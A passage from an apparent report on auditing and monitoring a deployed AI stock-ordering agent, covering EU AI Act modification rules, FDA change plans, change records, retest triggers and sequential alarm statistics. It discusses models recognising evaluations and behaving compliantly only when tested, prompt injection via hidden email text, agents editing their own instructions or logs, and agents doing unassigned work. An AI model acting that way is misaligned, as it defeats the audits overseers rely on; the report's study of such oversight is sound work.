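None of this determines how often anyone should audit the restocking agent. The theorem doesn't involve time or drift, so it applies equally on the day of an agent's audit and a year later. It also still applies after someone updates the guardrails, because the updated set is finite too. The reason to keep monitoring is that attackers find new prompts.

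The theorem also doesn't apply to the spending cap. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text that persuades the agent to order goods for $80,000. A guardrail might miss the text, but the ordering tool only has to compare the order total with the cap, and it refuses the order. An auditor can check that comparison once, and the finding holds until somebody changes the tool or gives the agent another way to pay. The cap also fits NIST's advice to limit the damage.

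*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains more clearly what mathematics rules out. Suppose a gatekeeper must read a program and decide whether it will ever do something forbidden. No procedure can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. For example, a program could check even numbers from 4 upwards and do the forbidden thing only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

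A time limit makes the check possible, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole allowed time and watch. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. Another solution is to intercept the forbidden action when the program attempts it, as the ordering tool does. Pérez-Acle also found that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. About 1.6 per cent of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught all of them. Random short programs are very different from AI agents, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents fail.

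*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a related theorem that no algorithm can certify in advance that a verified safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. This rules out a method that works for every system, but whether a particular agent loses the property is still an empirical question. If the restocking agent can rewrite its notes and instruction file but can't edit the ordering tool, an auditor can show that the monthly cap survives any edit the agent makes.

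### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also be wrong on the day it is done if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. If you picked one transcript of each kind at random, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than each company's older ones.

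These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question during a task or act on the answer. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

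The ordering tool applies the monthly cap on both simulated and real nights, so the cap isn't affected. But if the restocking agent keeps to 400 units only on nights that look simulated, it will pass a quarterly audit as easily as a yearly one, and the expiry model will count it as compliant all year.

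## Which changes do existing rules treat as needing a new assessment?

A certificate that lapses when the agent changes needs a rule for deciding which changes count. Regulators of medical devices and cars have written such rules because those products also receive software updates after approval, and the EU has written one for AI systems. Other schemes set an expiry date instead. Most of these rules don't cover a restocking agent, but an auditor drafting conditions for its certificate can borrow from them.

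### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for particular purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure (Annex III). Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is the company that puts the whole system on the market or into service, and it is often not the company that supplies the model.

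A substantial modification is a later change that the system provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, the purpose changes. If staff only lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page the vendor supplied, the case is much less clear. The risks may shift even though nobody has changed the code or the training data.

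A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* applies this even when the system stays with its current user. But it is debatable when the duty arises, because the definition of substantial modification requires that the change affects compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a change that "may affect" it. If a possible effect is enough, switching to an untested model probably requires a new assessment at once. Otherwise, somebody has to test the new model first to find out whether the assessment is necessary.

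A new assessment doesn't always require repeating every test or bringing in an independent assessor. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, in every Annex III area except biometrics. An employer that reassesses its hiring tool after a change of model may therefore be checking its own work.

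### Dates and guidance

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose an employer puts a hiring agent into service in November 2027 and the model provider redirects the agent's requests to a new model the following January. If the redirect counts as a significant change in design, the employer has to meet all the high-risk requirements because of another company's decision.

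Guidance on the EU AI Act is incomplete. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with others to follow. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies that adopted the rules early says businesses can find it hard to tell when a modification makes them responsible as a provider.

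The Act also requires post-market monitoring: the system provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This monitoring could detect changes that happen without an update, such as a growing memory. The Digital Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply, to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

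### Who becomes responsible

The Act's text, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, places a provider's duties on "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the retailer adds video analysis to its hiring tool, it may itself therefore have to produce the technical documentation and assess the tool.

The original system provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for failing to. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the original provider that it has modified the tool, so the company that knows the tool best may never learn of the change.

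Model providers fit this scheme badly. Read literally, "other third-party" could include a model provider whose redirect changes thousands of customers' systems overnight, which would make that company the provider of every one of those systems. That would be odd, because the company may not know that one of those customers uses its model to rank job applicants. It seems more natural to hold the system provider responsible, because it chose to build on a component it doesn't control. CERRE leaves the question open.

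A separate rule covers companies that modify a general-purpose model itself. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company normally becomes the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible below that threshold. Editing a prompt or saving a note involves no training, so neither could cross the threshold, however much it changed the agent's behaviour.

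### Changes approved in advance

Under the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. For other systems, the general definition of substantial modification similarly covers only changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment.

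US medical device law has a more detailed version. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency's guidance of December 2024 for devices with AI divides the plan into three parts:

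- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It states whether each will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will reach every device or only some.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will deliver the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

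A manufacturer can release a change described in the plan once the change passes the protocol's tests. If it fails, or falls outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply. In February 2020, before the plans had their own statute, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to capture usable images of the heart. The agency later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications.

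The two systems differ in who approves the plan. In the US, an FDA reviewer reads it before the device goes on sale. In the EU, the provider of a hiring tool usually writes the plan and carries out the assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. If they define it broadly, they could classify almost any later change as planned, and outsiders might not object until an authority investigated.

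An approved change to one system can also cause problems in another that nobody has modified. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update covered by the first program's plan makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second program then receives scores outside the range on which its maker validated it, and may get worse at warning staff. Likewise, if the restocking agent reads sales forecasts from another program, an improvement to those forecasts could change what the agent orders.

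### Software numbers in cars

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, covers software updates in vehicles. Before selling a type of car, the manufacturer needs approval for features such as steering and braking. It also needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing updates. The manufacturer must assess and record whether each update affects any approved feature.

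The regulation links software to an approval through an identification number called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so its software has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer must change the number when an update requires an extended or new approval, but an update to the music player doesn't change it. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval.

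An RXSWIN is more useful than OpenAI's constantly changing system_fingerprint because the manufacturer has already decided whether a change affects the approval. But an inspector who sees an unchanged number has to trust the manufacturer's decision.

The arrangement also depends on one company, the car manufacturer, controlling the approved software. No single company has that control over the restocking agent. The model provider, the wholesaler's staff and the agent itself can each change something that affects its orders, and none of them sees every change the others make.

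### Expiry dates and reporting periods

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Facchini notes that an employer may rely on the result for up to a year. The law does not separately require a new audit when the model changes. If an employer audited a hiring tool built on gemini-3.7-flash in September 2026, it could keep citing that audit until September 2027 despite Google's redirect in October, unless someone successfully argued that the tool was no longer the same one.

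A yearly rule is easy for everyone to apply. An employer doesn't have to decide what counts as a substantial change, and a candidate can check the date of the audit. But the rule lets an employer wait until the next annual audit to retest after a major change, and it requires a new audit even if nothing has changed.

Accountants can assess a company's controls over a period instead of on a single date. SOC 2 is a widely used report on how a service company protects its systems and data. In a Type I report, an auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also examines whether those controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

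Suppose the wholesaler requires two people to approve every prompt edit. A Type I auditor would check that this control was in place on 1 March. A Type II auditor might randomly pick ten of the 40 edits made between March and August and check that each had both approvals. If only one of the 40 lacked an approval, the auditor would have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. The auditor also needs a complete list of edits. If the list includes only those made by staff, the auditor can't sample the ones the agent made to its own instruction file.

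Even a perfect Type II report wouldn't show that the agent remained bounded. Each of the three reasonable edits that removed the restocking agent's limits could have had two approvals. The report also covers only a past period, so one for March to August provides no evidence about September.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, adds repeated tests of the agent itself. A certificate lasts a year, and the certified company has to repeat technical tests at least every quarter to keep it. More frequent tests shorten the time an agent is in breach only if the company tests the deployed agent in its current state. A quarterly test of a fresh copy with no saved notes wouldn't detect a problem in the deployed copy's memory.

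| Regime | What stays fixed | What may change freely | What triggers a review | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose and compliance, as first assessed | Planned changes, and others that affect neither | An unplanned change that affects either | System provider, or whoever makes the change |
| FDA change plan | Intended use, and whatever the plan leaves out | Changes in the plan that pass its tests | A significant change outside the plan, or a failed test | Manufacturer |
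| UN Regulation 156 | Software relevant to an approval | Other software, once the manufacturer has assessed the update | An update that affects an approved feature | Manufacturer |
| New York City bias audit | No particular version | Anything, for up to a year | The audit's age | Employer |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls under examination | The product, while the controls work | The next reporting period | Company; auditor, by sampling |
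| AIUC-1 | The standard's requirements | Changes between tests, if the agent still passes | Quarterly tests and yearly renewal | Company and its testers |

### A new model under two regimes

The AI Act wouldn't treat the restocking agent as high-risk, because ordering stock isn't one of the purposes in Annex III. But the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. If the restocking agent began logging which warehouse workers miscounted stock, and a second agent used the log to rate them, the two together might fall under the Act's rules on employment.

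Suppose the Act did apply, and the wholesaler was the system provider because it had built the agent itself. Whether a redirect to a new model counts as a substantial modification depends first on the wholesaler's original assessment. If the assessment planned for successor models and set a test for them, a successor that passes is a planned change. If it named only one model, the wholesaler has to check whether the new one affects compliance, for example by making the agent less accurate. CERRE treats a vendor's swap of the underlying model the same way.

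Under an FDA-style plan, the wholesaler would have to write that test in advance. The description could allow "a newer model from the same provider". The protocol could require 200 simulated nights without a breach, plus a night on which every shelf is full and a supplier offers a discount. The impact assessment would cover side effects, such as losing control of the temperature setting.

This works well when the wholesaler chooses the date of the switch, but it fails when the model provider redirects requests on the day it announces the change, because the protocol assumes that the manufacturer can hold back an update until the update passes its tests. The wholesaler would have to stop the agent until the tests were finished, which it could do only if it noticed the redirect.

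### A prompt edit under the same regimes

CERRE's proposed list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes revised system prompts only when they unlock new capabilities. An edit that removes a limit may not unlock any. For example, removing the 400-unit limit from the agent's prompt let it order 3,000 units, which it had always been capable of doing.

The second half of the EU's definition, which covers changes to the intended purpose, may work better here if the wholesaler described that purpose precisely enough. An agent instructed to hold more stock "where demand may rise" clearly no longer fits the description "keep 40 products between 200 and 400 units", but it would still fit "manage stock". A system provider that wants few reassessments therefore has a reason to be vague. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) recommends more precise and testable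 statements of purpose, which would leave providers less room for vagueness.

If the wholesaler had bought the agent from a vendor, the employee who made this edit could have unknowingly turned the wholesaler into the system provider. After a one-minute change to a text file, the wholesaler would then have duties that it may have no staff to perform.

Under an FDA-style plan, the wholesaler could list routine edits, such as new suppliers or delivery days, and test each one. Removing the upper limit would fall outside the plan because it changes what the agent is for. The plan's impact assessment would also have to consider changes together, since each of the three reasonable edits might look acceptable alone.

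CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the AI Act, in which an authority could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. CERRE otherwise wants routine changes to stay outside the regime, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Its series of papers received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. The concern is still reasonable, because staff would probably stop correcting details such as phone numbers if every correction required a new assessment.

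### Notes that change every night

The EU's exception for learning systems seems to cover the restocking agent's memory. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't require any change to the model's weights. An agent that notes a supplier's late deliveries and orders earlier next time seems to fit that description.

But the exception covers only changes that the wholesaler determined in advance, and nobody can list a year of notes before the agent writes them. The wholesaler could describe the notes by topic, such as delivery times and prices. That description would also cover the discount notes that lead the agent to overbuy, since each is a true statement about a price. With a narrower description, the agent would fall outside the plan whenever it noted something unexpected, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

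The FDA's guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ from one device to another, so a plan could in principle cover memory, but its protocol would be expensive to follow. If the wholesaler treats each night's notes as an update and runs the 200 simulated nights before accepting them, it has to simulate 73,000 nights a year. It could save time by running them in parallel, but the tests would still use far more computing than the agent's real work.

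Testing only after large changes saves money, but the rule has to specify a baseline for measuring change. Suppose the agent's notes raise its typical order for one product by 0.5 per cent a night, starting from 180 units. A rule that calls for a review when orders rise by 5 per cent from one night to the next would never trigger one, even though the order would reach 900 units after 323 nights. A rule that compares each order with the certified level of 180 would trigger a review on the tenth night. Rules for discrete updates can easily use the wrong baseline, because it is natural to compare a new version with the previous one.

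Even the better comparison would miss a change in an agent's notes that hadn't yet affected its orders, as with the customer service agent that Shao and colleagues tested. A rule based on behaviour detects such a change only after the agent starts to misbehave, unless the auditor also tests the agent in new situations.

Ferrario discusses a similar case, in which a company retrains a hospital's triage system overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. Hospital engineers also make changes. The system's accuracy remains stable and the company insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians no longer think so. Ferrario proposes that an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps its function, its list of requirements for acceptable performance, and its overall level of performance against them. The company had added fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation,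 which changed the list of requirements. The hospital would therefore have a new system, unless the company had planned for this change in advance.

This is more useful for memory than a list of permitted edits, because it lets the notes change as long as the agent performs as before. Its weakness is that the overall level combines many requirements into one number. Suppose the wholesaler averages two scores, one for avoiding shortages and one for avoiding excess stock. An agent that scores 90 and 100 at the audit averages 95. If it later scores 100 and 90, it still averages 95, although it has started to overbuy. The wholesaler would need to set a separate minimum for each score.

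Memory also raises the question of whether two copies of an agent are the same system. Suppose the wholesaler runs the restocking agent in ten warehouses, with the same model, prompt and tools. On the day of the audit, all ten have empty notes, so the auditor tests one and certifies them all. Six months later, each copy has notes about its own suppliers and managers, and the one whose manager praises discounts may be the only one that overbuys. An auditor who retests the same warehouse every quarter could miss the problem. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for when evidence about one copy applies to another.

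## What would continuous compliance have to record and retest?

Under continuous compliance, the wholesaler would record what the restocking agent consisted of on every run, and somebody would retest it whenever a change could affect its limits. If ten warehouses each run a copy, each copy needs its own record, because after six months its notes differ from those of the other nine. Several groups published designs for this in 2026 that are detailed enough to apply to the restocking agent, but nobody has shown that they prevent harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out one of the fullest designs and lists seven untested hypotheses about whether it works.

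### The change record

An auditor should be able to tell from the record, even months later, what the model received on a given night and who had changed it. The table lists the minimum to record for the restocking agent.

| Item | What to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | The exact name in each request | Deployer |
| Served model | The model name and any configuration label in each response; changes to servers, routing and safety filters | Provider (the deployer can only save what the response contains) |
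| Settings | Software release and all values in force, including defaults | Deployer; provider, for whatever it hosts |
| System prompt | The full text as sent, with its hash and version | Deployer |
| Instruction files | A copy, hash and version of each file | Deployer |
| Tools and permissions | Tool list, code version of the ordering tool, spending cap, access rights | Deployer |
| Memory | Dated snapshots from before and after each run | Deployer; provider, if it stores the notes |
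| Authorisation | Who proposed and approved each change, when and why | Deployer |
| The audit | Versions of the tests, simulator and pass marks | Auditor |

*Anumati* (2026) combines the model name, tool list, system prompt and settings into a single hash. This quickly shows that something has changed, but not what, so the wholesaler should also keep a hash for each item. It should hash the memory separately, or the combined hash would change every night. It also needs to keep the text itself, since a prompt can't be recovered from its hash. Facchini could repeat the 2025 audit with identical prompts only because the prompt files had been kept as they were sent.

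The served model is the hardest row to fill in. Claude Fable 5.1's answers shifted within five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same, so saving that name isn't enough. Facchini proposes that every response include the requested name, the served model and a fingerprint of the configuration. Until providers supply all three, the wholesaler should mark whatever is missing as unknown instead of assuming that nothing changed.

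*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every entry in the record with its source: a measurement, the live configuration, a signed document, a named person's word, or nothing. Suppose a policy document describes the agent's access to the stock database as read-only, but the agent's password also allows writing. The record would show the conflict, whereas a record compiled from policy documents would show just the read-only access.

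AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends a sign-off for every prompt change that reaches the live agent. A sign-off proves little if the approver accepts everything within two seconds. For people who approve an agent's actions, Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long they take and how often they refuse, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal to see whether they catch it. The wholesaler could do the same for people who review prompt edits. A fake request to delete the 400-unit limit would test the reviewer well, as long as the system blocks it from reaching the agent.

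The audit needs a version number because a better audit can make an unchanged agent look worse. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make shopping assistants fail, with and without help from AI agents. Their success rate was 4.0 per cent without help and 14.2 per cent with it. An auditor who adopted such a tool between two audits might find more than three times as many failures and wrongly conclude that the agent had drifted.

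The record also needs protection from tampering. *Recursive Governance* (2026) calls for a log that people can add to but can't alter without leaving a trace, and that reviewers outside the business team can read. The restocking agent shouldn't have permission to edit the log, because it could remove the evidence of its own changes.

### Three grades of trigger

*Recursive Governance* also proposes comparing the prompt's hash with the approved hash at every run and suspending the agent if they differ. This check would probably have caught Grok's restored instructions at the first reply, but it would also suspend the restocking agent if someone corrected a typo in its prompt.

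Srivastava avoids this by linking each test result to the parts of the agent it depends on. The consequence of a change then depends on the strength of that link and the size of the change.

| Size of the change | If the result depends heavily on the changed part | If it depends on it somewhat | If it hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (a patch) | Human review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Small | New test | Human review | Nothing |
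| Large | The result lapses | New test | Human review |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. Changing the model would invalidate the finding about the 400-unit limit but not the one about the monthly cap.

The weak point of Srivastava's table is that it grades changes by size. An edit from "400" to "4,000" looks like a patch, so it would lead only to a review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that a large change can be irrelevant while a small one matters. Grading each change by the limits it could affect is safer. The table also does not account for many small patches adding up, for which Srivastava advises a separate limit on cumulative change.

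For the restocking agent, three grades are probably enough:

- **Log only:** the change can't plausibly affect a limit.
- **Quick retest:** the change might affect a limit, so the agent keeps working while somebody tests it before a fixed deadline, such as two days.
- **Suspend:** the change removes something that a limit depends on, or the agent has already broken a limit.

Suspension needn't empty the shelves. The agent can keep drafting orders while an employee approves each one, until the auditor has retested it.

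| Event | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff correct a supplier's phone number | Log only | No limit depends on it |
| A monitor detects a change behind the same model name | Quick retest | Such changes are often harmless |
| A software update changes a default | Quick retest | The new default may affect memory or permissions |
| The notes outgrow the amount the auditor tested | Quick retest | The finding about memory has expired |
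| The record for one night is missing | Quick retest | Nobody can show that the agent stayed the same |
| The provider redirects requests to another model | Suspend | The finding about the stock limit concerned the old model |
| Someone edits the stock band, cap or stopping point | Suspend | The certificate rests on those lines |
| The agent gains a scheduling tool | Suspend | It could now create its own tasks |
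| The agent orders above 400 units | Suspend | It has broken a limit |

Changes that the wholesaler plans and tests in advance need no suspension. The certificate should also expire on a fixed date in case something is missing from the record. Srivastava suggests between 90 days and a year, depending on the risk, but these figures are only examples, and no data support them.

A change of model should also prompt a review of the agent's rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) replayed four past failures of coding agents on a newer model, and three didn't recur, with or without the rules written to prevent them. It recommends recording which model each rule was written for and when to test the rule again. Deleting rules that are no longer needed could keep instruction files short, but four failures are very few. A rule with no visible effect on one model may also matter on the next,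 so the wholesaler shouldn't delete a stock limit just because a retest showed no effect.

Instruction files also go out of date when nobody edits them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that 40.4 per cent of the files in its maintenance sample had only one recorded modification. It recommends naming an owner for each file and reviewing the file after agent errors, after related changes elsewhere, and at regular intervals.

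### Retesting an agent whose memory changes every night

The wholesaler has three main ways to deal with changing notes.

| Approach | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retest at intervals | Problems present on the test date | A sudden change between tests |
| Limit what the agent may store | Growth beyond the amount or type of notes tested | Permitted notes that are true but one-sided |
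| Test with a copy of the live notes | The effect of this copy's actual notes | Notes that it hasn't written yet |

Interval tests are the simplest, but they help only if the auditor loads realistic notes.

A storage limit keeps the agent closer to what the auditor tested. If the auditor has tested it with up to 60 nights of notes, the software could delete notes older than that. The agent would then lose last December's demand figures, which a stock manager would want when ordering for this December. The software could instead limit notes to fixed fields, such as supplier, delivery time and price. The agent could no longer write itself a reminder to look for discounts tomorrow, but 50 accurate prices from discount nights could still lead it to overbuy.

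Testing the agent with its live notes is the most direct check. The wholesaler copies one warehouse's stock data and notes into a simulator, runs the tests there, and discards whatever the agent writes during them so that the tests don't change its memory.

Real notes should also make the test look more realistic. Lim and Neo started their coding tests from real sessions and had a judge compare the results with other real sessions. The judge picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42 per cent of the time, the untouched originals 43 per cent, and tests invented by the auditing model 29 per cent. Across 900 continued sessions, no agent stated outright that it was being tested, though an agent could suspect this without writing it down. Someone auditing a restocking agent could similarly take one warehouse's records from an ordinary day and change one thing, such as a supplier's offer.

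To look further ahead, the auditor could run the copy for another 60 simulated nights and let it keep its new notes throughout. If the customer service agent that Shao and colleagues studied had been tested this way at round 50, the auditor might have seen the refunds start before real customers did. But the simulated managers and suppliers would have to behave realistically, because the agent learns from their feedback.

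A sensible combination for the restocking agent is a 60-night storage limit, a short weekly test with the live notes, and a longer quarterly simulation. The weekly test needs to cover all ten warehouses, since one manager's praise for discounts affects only the copy of the agent at that manager's warehouse.

### Does the agent stop, save and leave things alone?

Ordinary test nights mostly show whether an agent can restock shelves. To test whether it still stays within its limits, the auditor has to give it chances to exceed them.

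One such chance is the night when the shelves are full and a supplier offers a discount. The agent should order nothing and end the run. If it spends the next 15 minutes comparing suppliers, it hasn't broken the stock limit, but it has kept working after reaching its target.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) shows why this is worth measuring. Its agents could keep querying a source that returned useless results. When told they had a limit of eight actions, they typically answered at the eighth, and when the limit was 16, they typically answered at the sixteenth. The higher limit roughly doubled calls to the failing source without improving success. These were fairly small open models, so newer ones may do better. Disabling the source after the model had judged five of its results useless made the stopping point depend on the evidence. The wholesaler could similarly have the software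 end the run once every product is within the band, and the auditor could then check that code instead of trusting the model to stop.

In a second test, the auditor simulates the same night with monthly spending caps of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, changing nothing else. Suppose the agent spends $2,000 that night under the lowest cap and $7,000 under the next. It has spent 10 per cent of the extra $50,000, although the shelves needed nothing more. For a bounded agent, that share should be close to zero.

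Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this in *EcoAgent-Bench*, using 72 questions that a cheap search could answer. They priced each action in made-up units and raised the budget from 90 to 240 and then 480.

| Model | Average spending at 90 | At 240 | At 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when given larger budgets, and two overspent on average at the lowest budget. Each model answered each question only once per budget, but the pattern is consistent. Low spending doesn't prove good judgement. On 115 other questions that needed an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 used it at most three times, even when its budget allowed it.

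The auditor also needs to test nights on which the agent should act, such as one with five products below 200 units, because an agent that never orders anything would pass every test of restraint. Wu and colleagues score a model separately on tasks that favour spending and tasks that favour saving, then report the worse score, so a high score on one kind of task can't hide a low score on the other.

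To test whether a coding agent would do work nobody had assigned, Lim and Neo had a simulated user ask it only "how" and "why" questions, which it should have answered without changing anything. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. An auditor of the restocking agent could leave an obvious mistake in the supplier list, or a message in which someone wonders whether to renegotiate a contract. The agent may report either, but it shouldn't act on them. This test should cover at least two successive nights, because the agent could leave itself a task in its notes one night and start work on it the next.

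The test prompt must match the real one. If the auditor adds "do not renegotiate contracts", the test checks whether the agent obeys that instruction, not whether it stays within its job without being told. Qu raises this problem about tests that list what the agent may do. In one of Qu's examples, a user asks for a tidy-up, and three of four coding agents delete an old settings file that the user never mentioned.

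### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent breaks a limit on a fraction r of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest violation rate consistent with n clean runs at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations a year at that rate, with nightly runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 |
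| 300 | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

After 300 simulated nights without a breach, the auditor can conclude only that the agent probably fails on fewer than one night in 100, not that it is safe. A single breach in those 300 nights would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the auditor would need about 470 nights in total, with no second breach, to bring it back to 1 per cent. The auditor should choose the tolerated rate before testing, as Srivastava requires, because an auditor who chose it afterwards would be tempted to pick a rate that the agent had already met.

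A quick retest of 30 nights has about a 96 per cent chance of catching a problem that occurs on one night in ten, but only a 26 per cent chance if it occurs on one in 100. It makes sense to fill those 30 nights with difficult cases, where a faulty agent would fail more often. The result then applies only to difficult nights, so the retest can't replace a test on 300 ordinary ones. Repeating one easy night 300 times doesn't help much either, because it bounds the failure rate only for that night.

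### An alarm that works at any time

The auditor could also monitor the real runs between audits. Applying an ordinary 5 per cent test every month would cause too many false alarms, because with 12 independent tests the chance of at least one is 46 per cent. Sequential monitoring lets the auditor check after every run without this problem:

1. The auditor chooses a tolerated violation rate, p, and starts a score at 1.
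2. After each run, a program multiplies the score by 1 + λ(x − p), where x is 1 if the agent broke a limit and 0 if it didn't.
3. The program raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

The number λ controls how much each run changes the score. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) gives the best fixed value as (r − p) / (p(1 − p)), where r is the violation rate the auditor wants to detect. If p is 1 per cent and r is 3 per cent, λ is 0.02 / 0.0099, or about 2.02. A violation then multiplies the score by 3, and a clean run multiplies it by about 0.98.

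If the true rate is no higher than p, the average multiplier is no higher than 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the auditor keeps watching. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule, with the threshold equal to 1 divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

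If the true violation rate is 3 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln 0.9798, or 0.0132 per run. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which would take roughly 230 runs on average if the score landed exactly on 20. The score usually jumps past 20, so the average is nearer 260. Violations close together raise the alarm much sooner, and three within the first 17 runs are enough.

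For the restocking agent, 230 runs take almost eight months, and it would break the limit about seven times before the alarm. Any order above 400 units should suspend the agent straight away, so this method is better suited to minor lapses, such as failing to stop when the work is done. It also works well for busier agents, since one that handles 500 requests a day would complete 230 runs in half a day.

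A long clean record slows the alarm. After 365 clean nights, the score has shrunk to about 0.0006. If the violation rate then jumps to 3 per cent, the alarm takes about 800 more runs on average. The wholesaler could restart the score at 1 after every important change. With 12 restarts a year, it should expect at most 0.6 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 240 would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but detection would then take about 420 runs.

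The score is at least easy to use with an agent that learns, because it counts broken limits rather than changes in behaviour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that monitors with a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn or drift. For example, a monitor that compares this month's orders with last month's would react to useful learning, such as ordering earlier from a slow supplier.

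The program also needs to detect when the agent has broken a limit. A stock limit is easy to check, but a person may have to judge whether an email exceeded the agent's task. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human judgements with many from another model. In a simulation where the risk passed the allowed level at step 280, this method raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500. A standard monitor raised one at about step 530.

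### Testing an update before it takes effect

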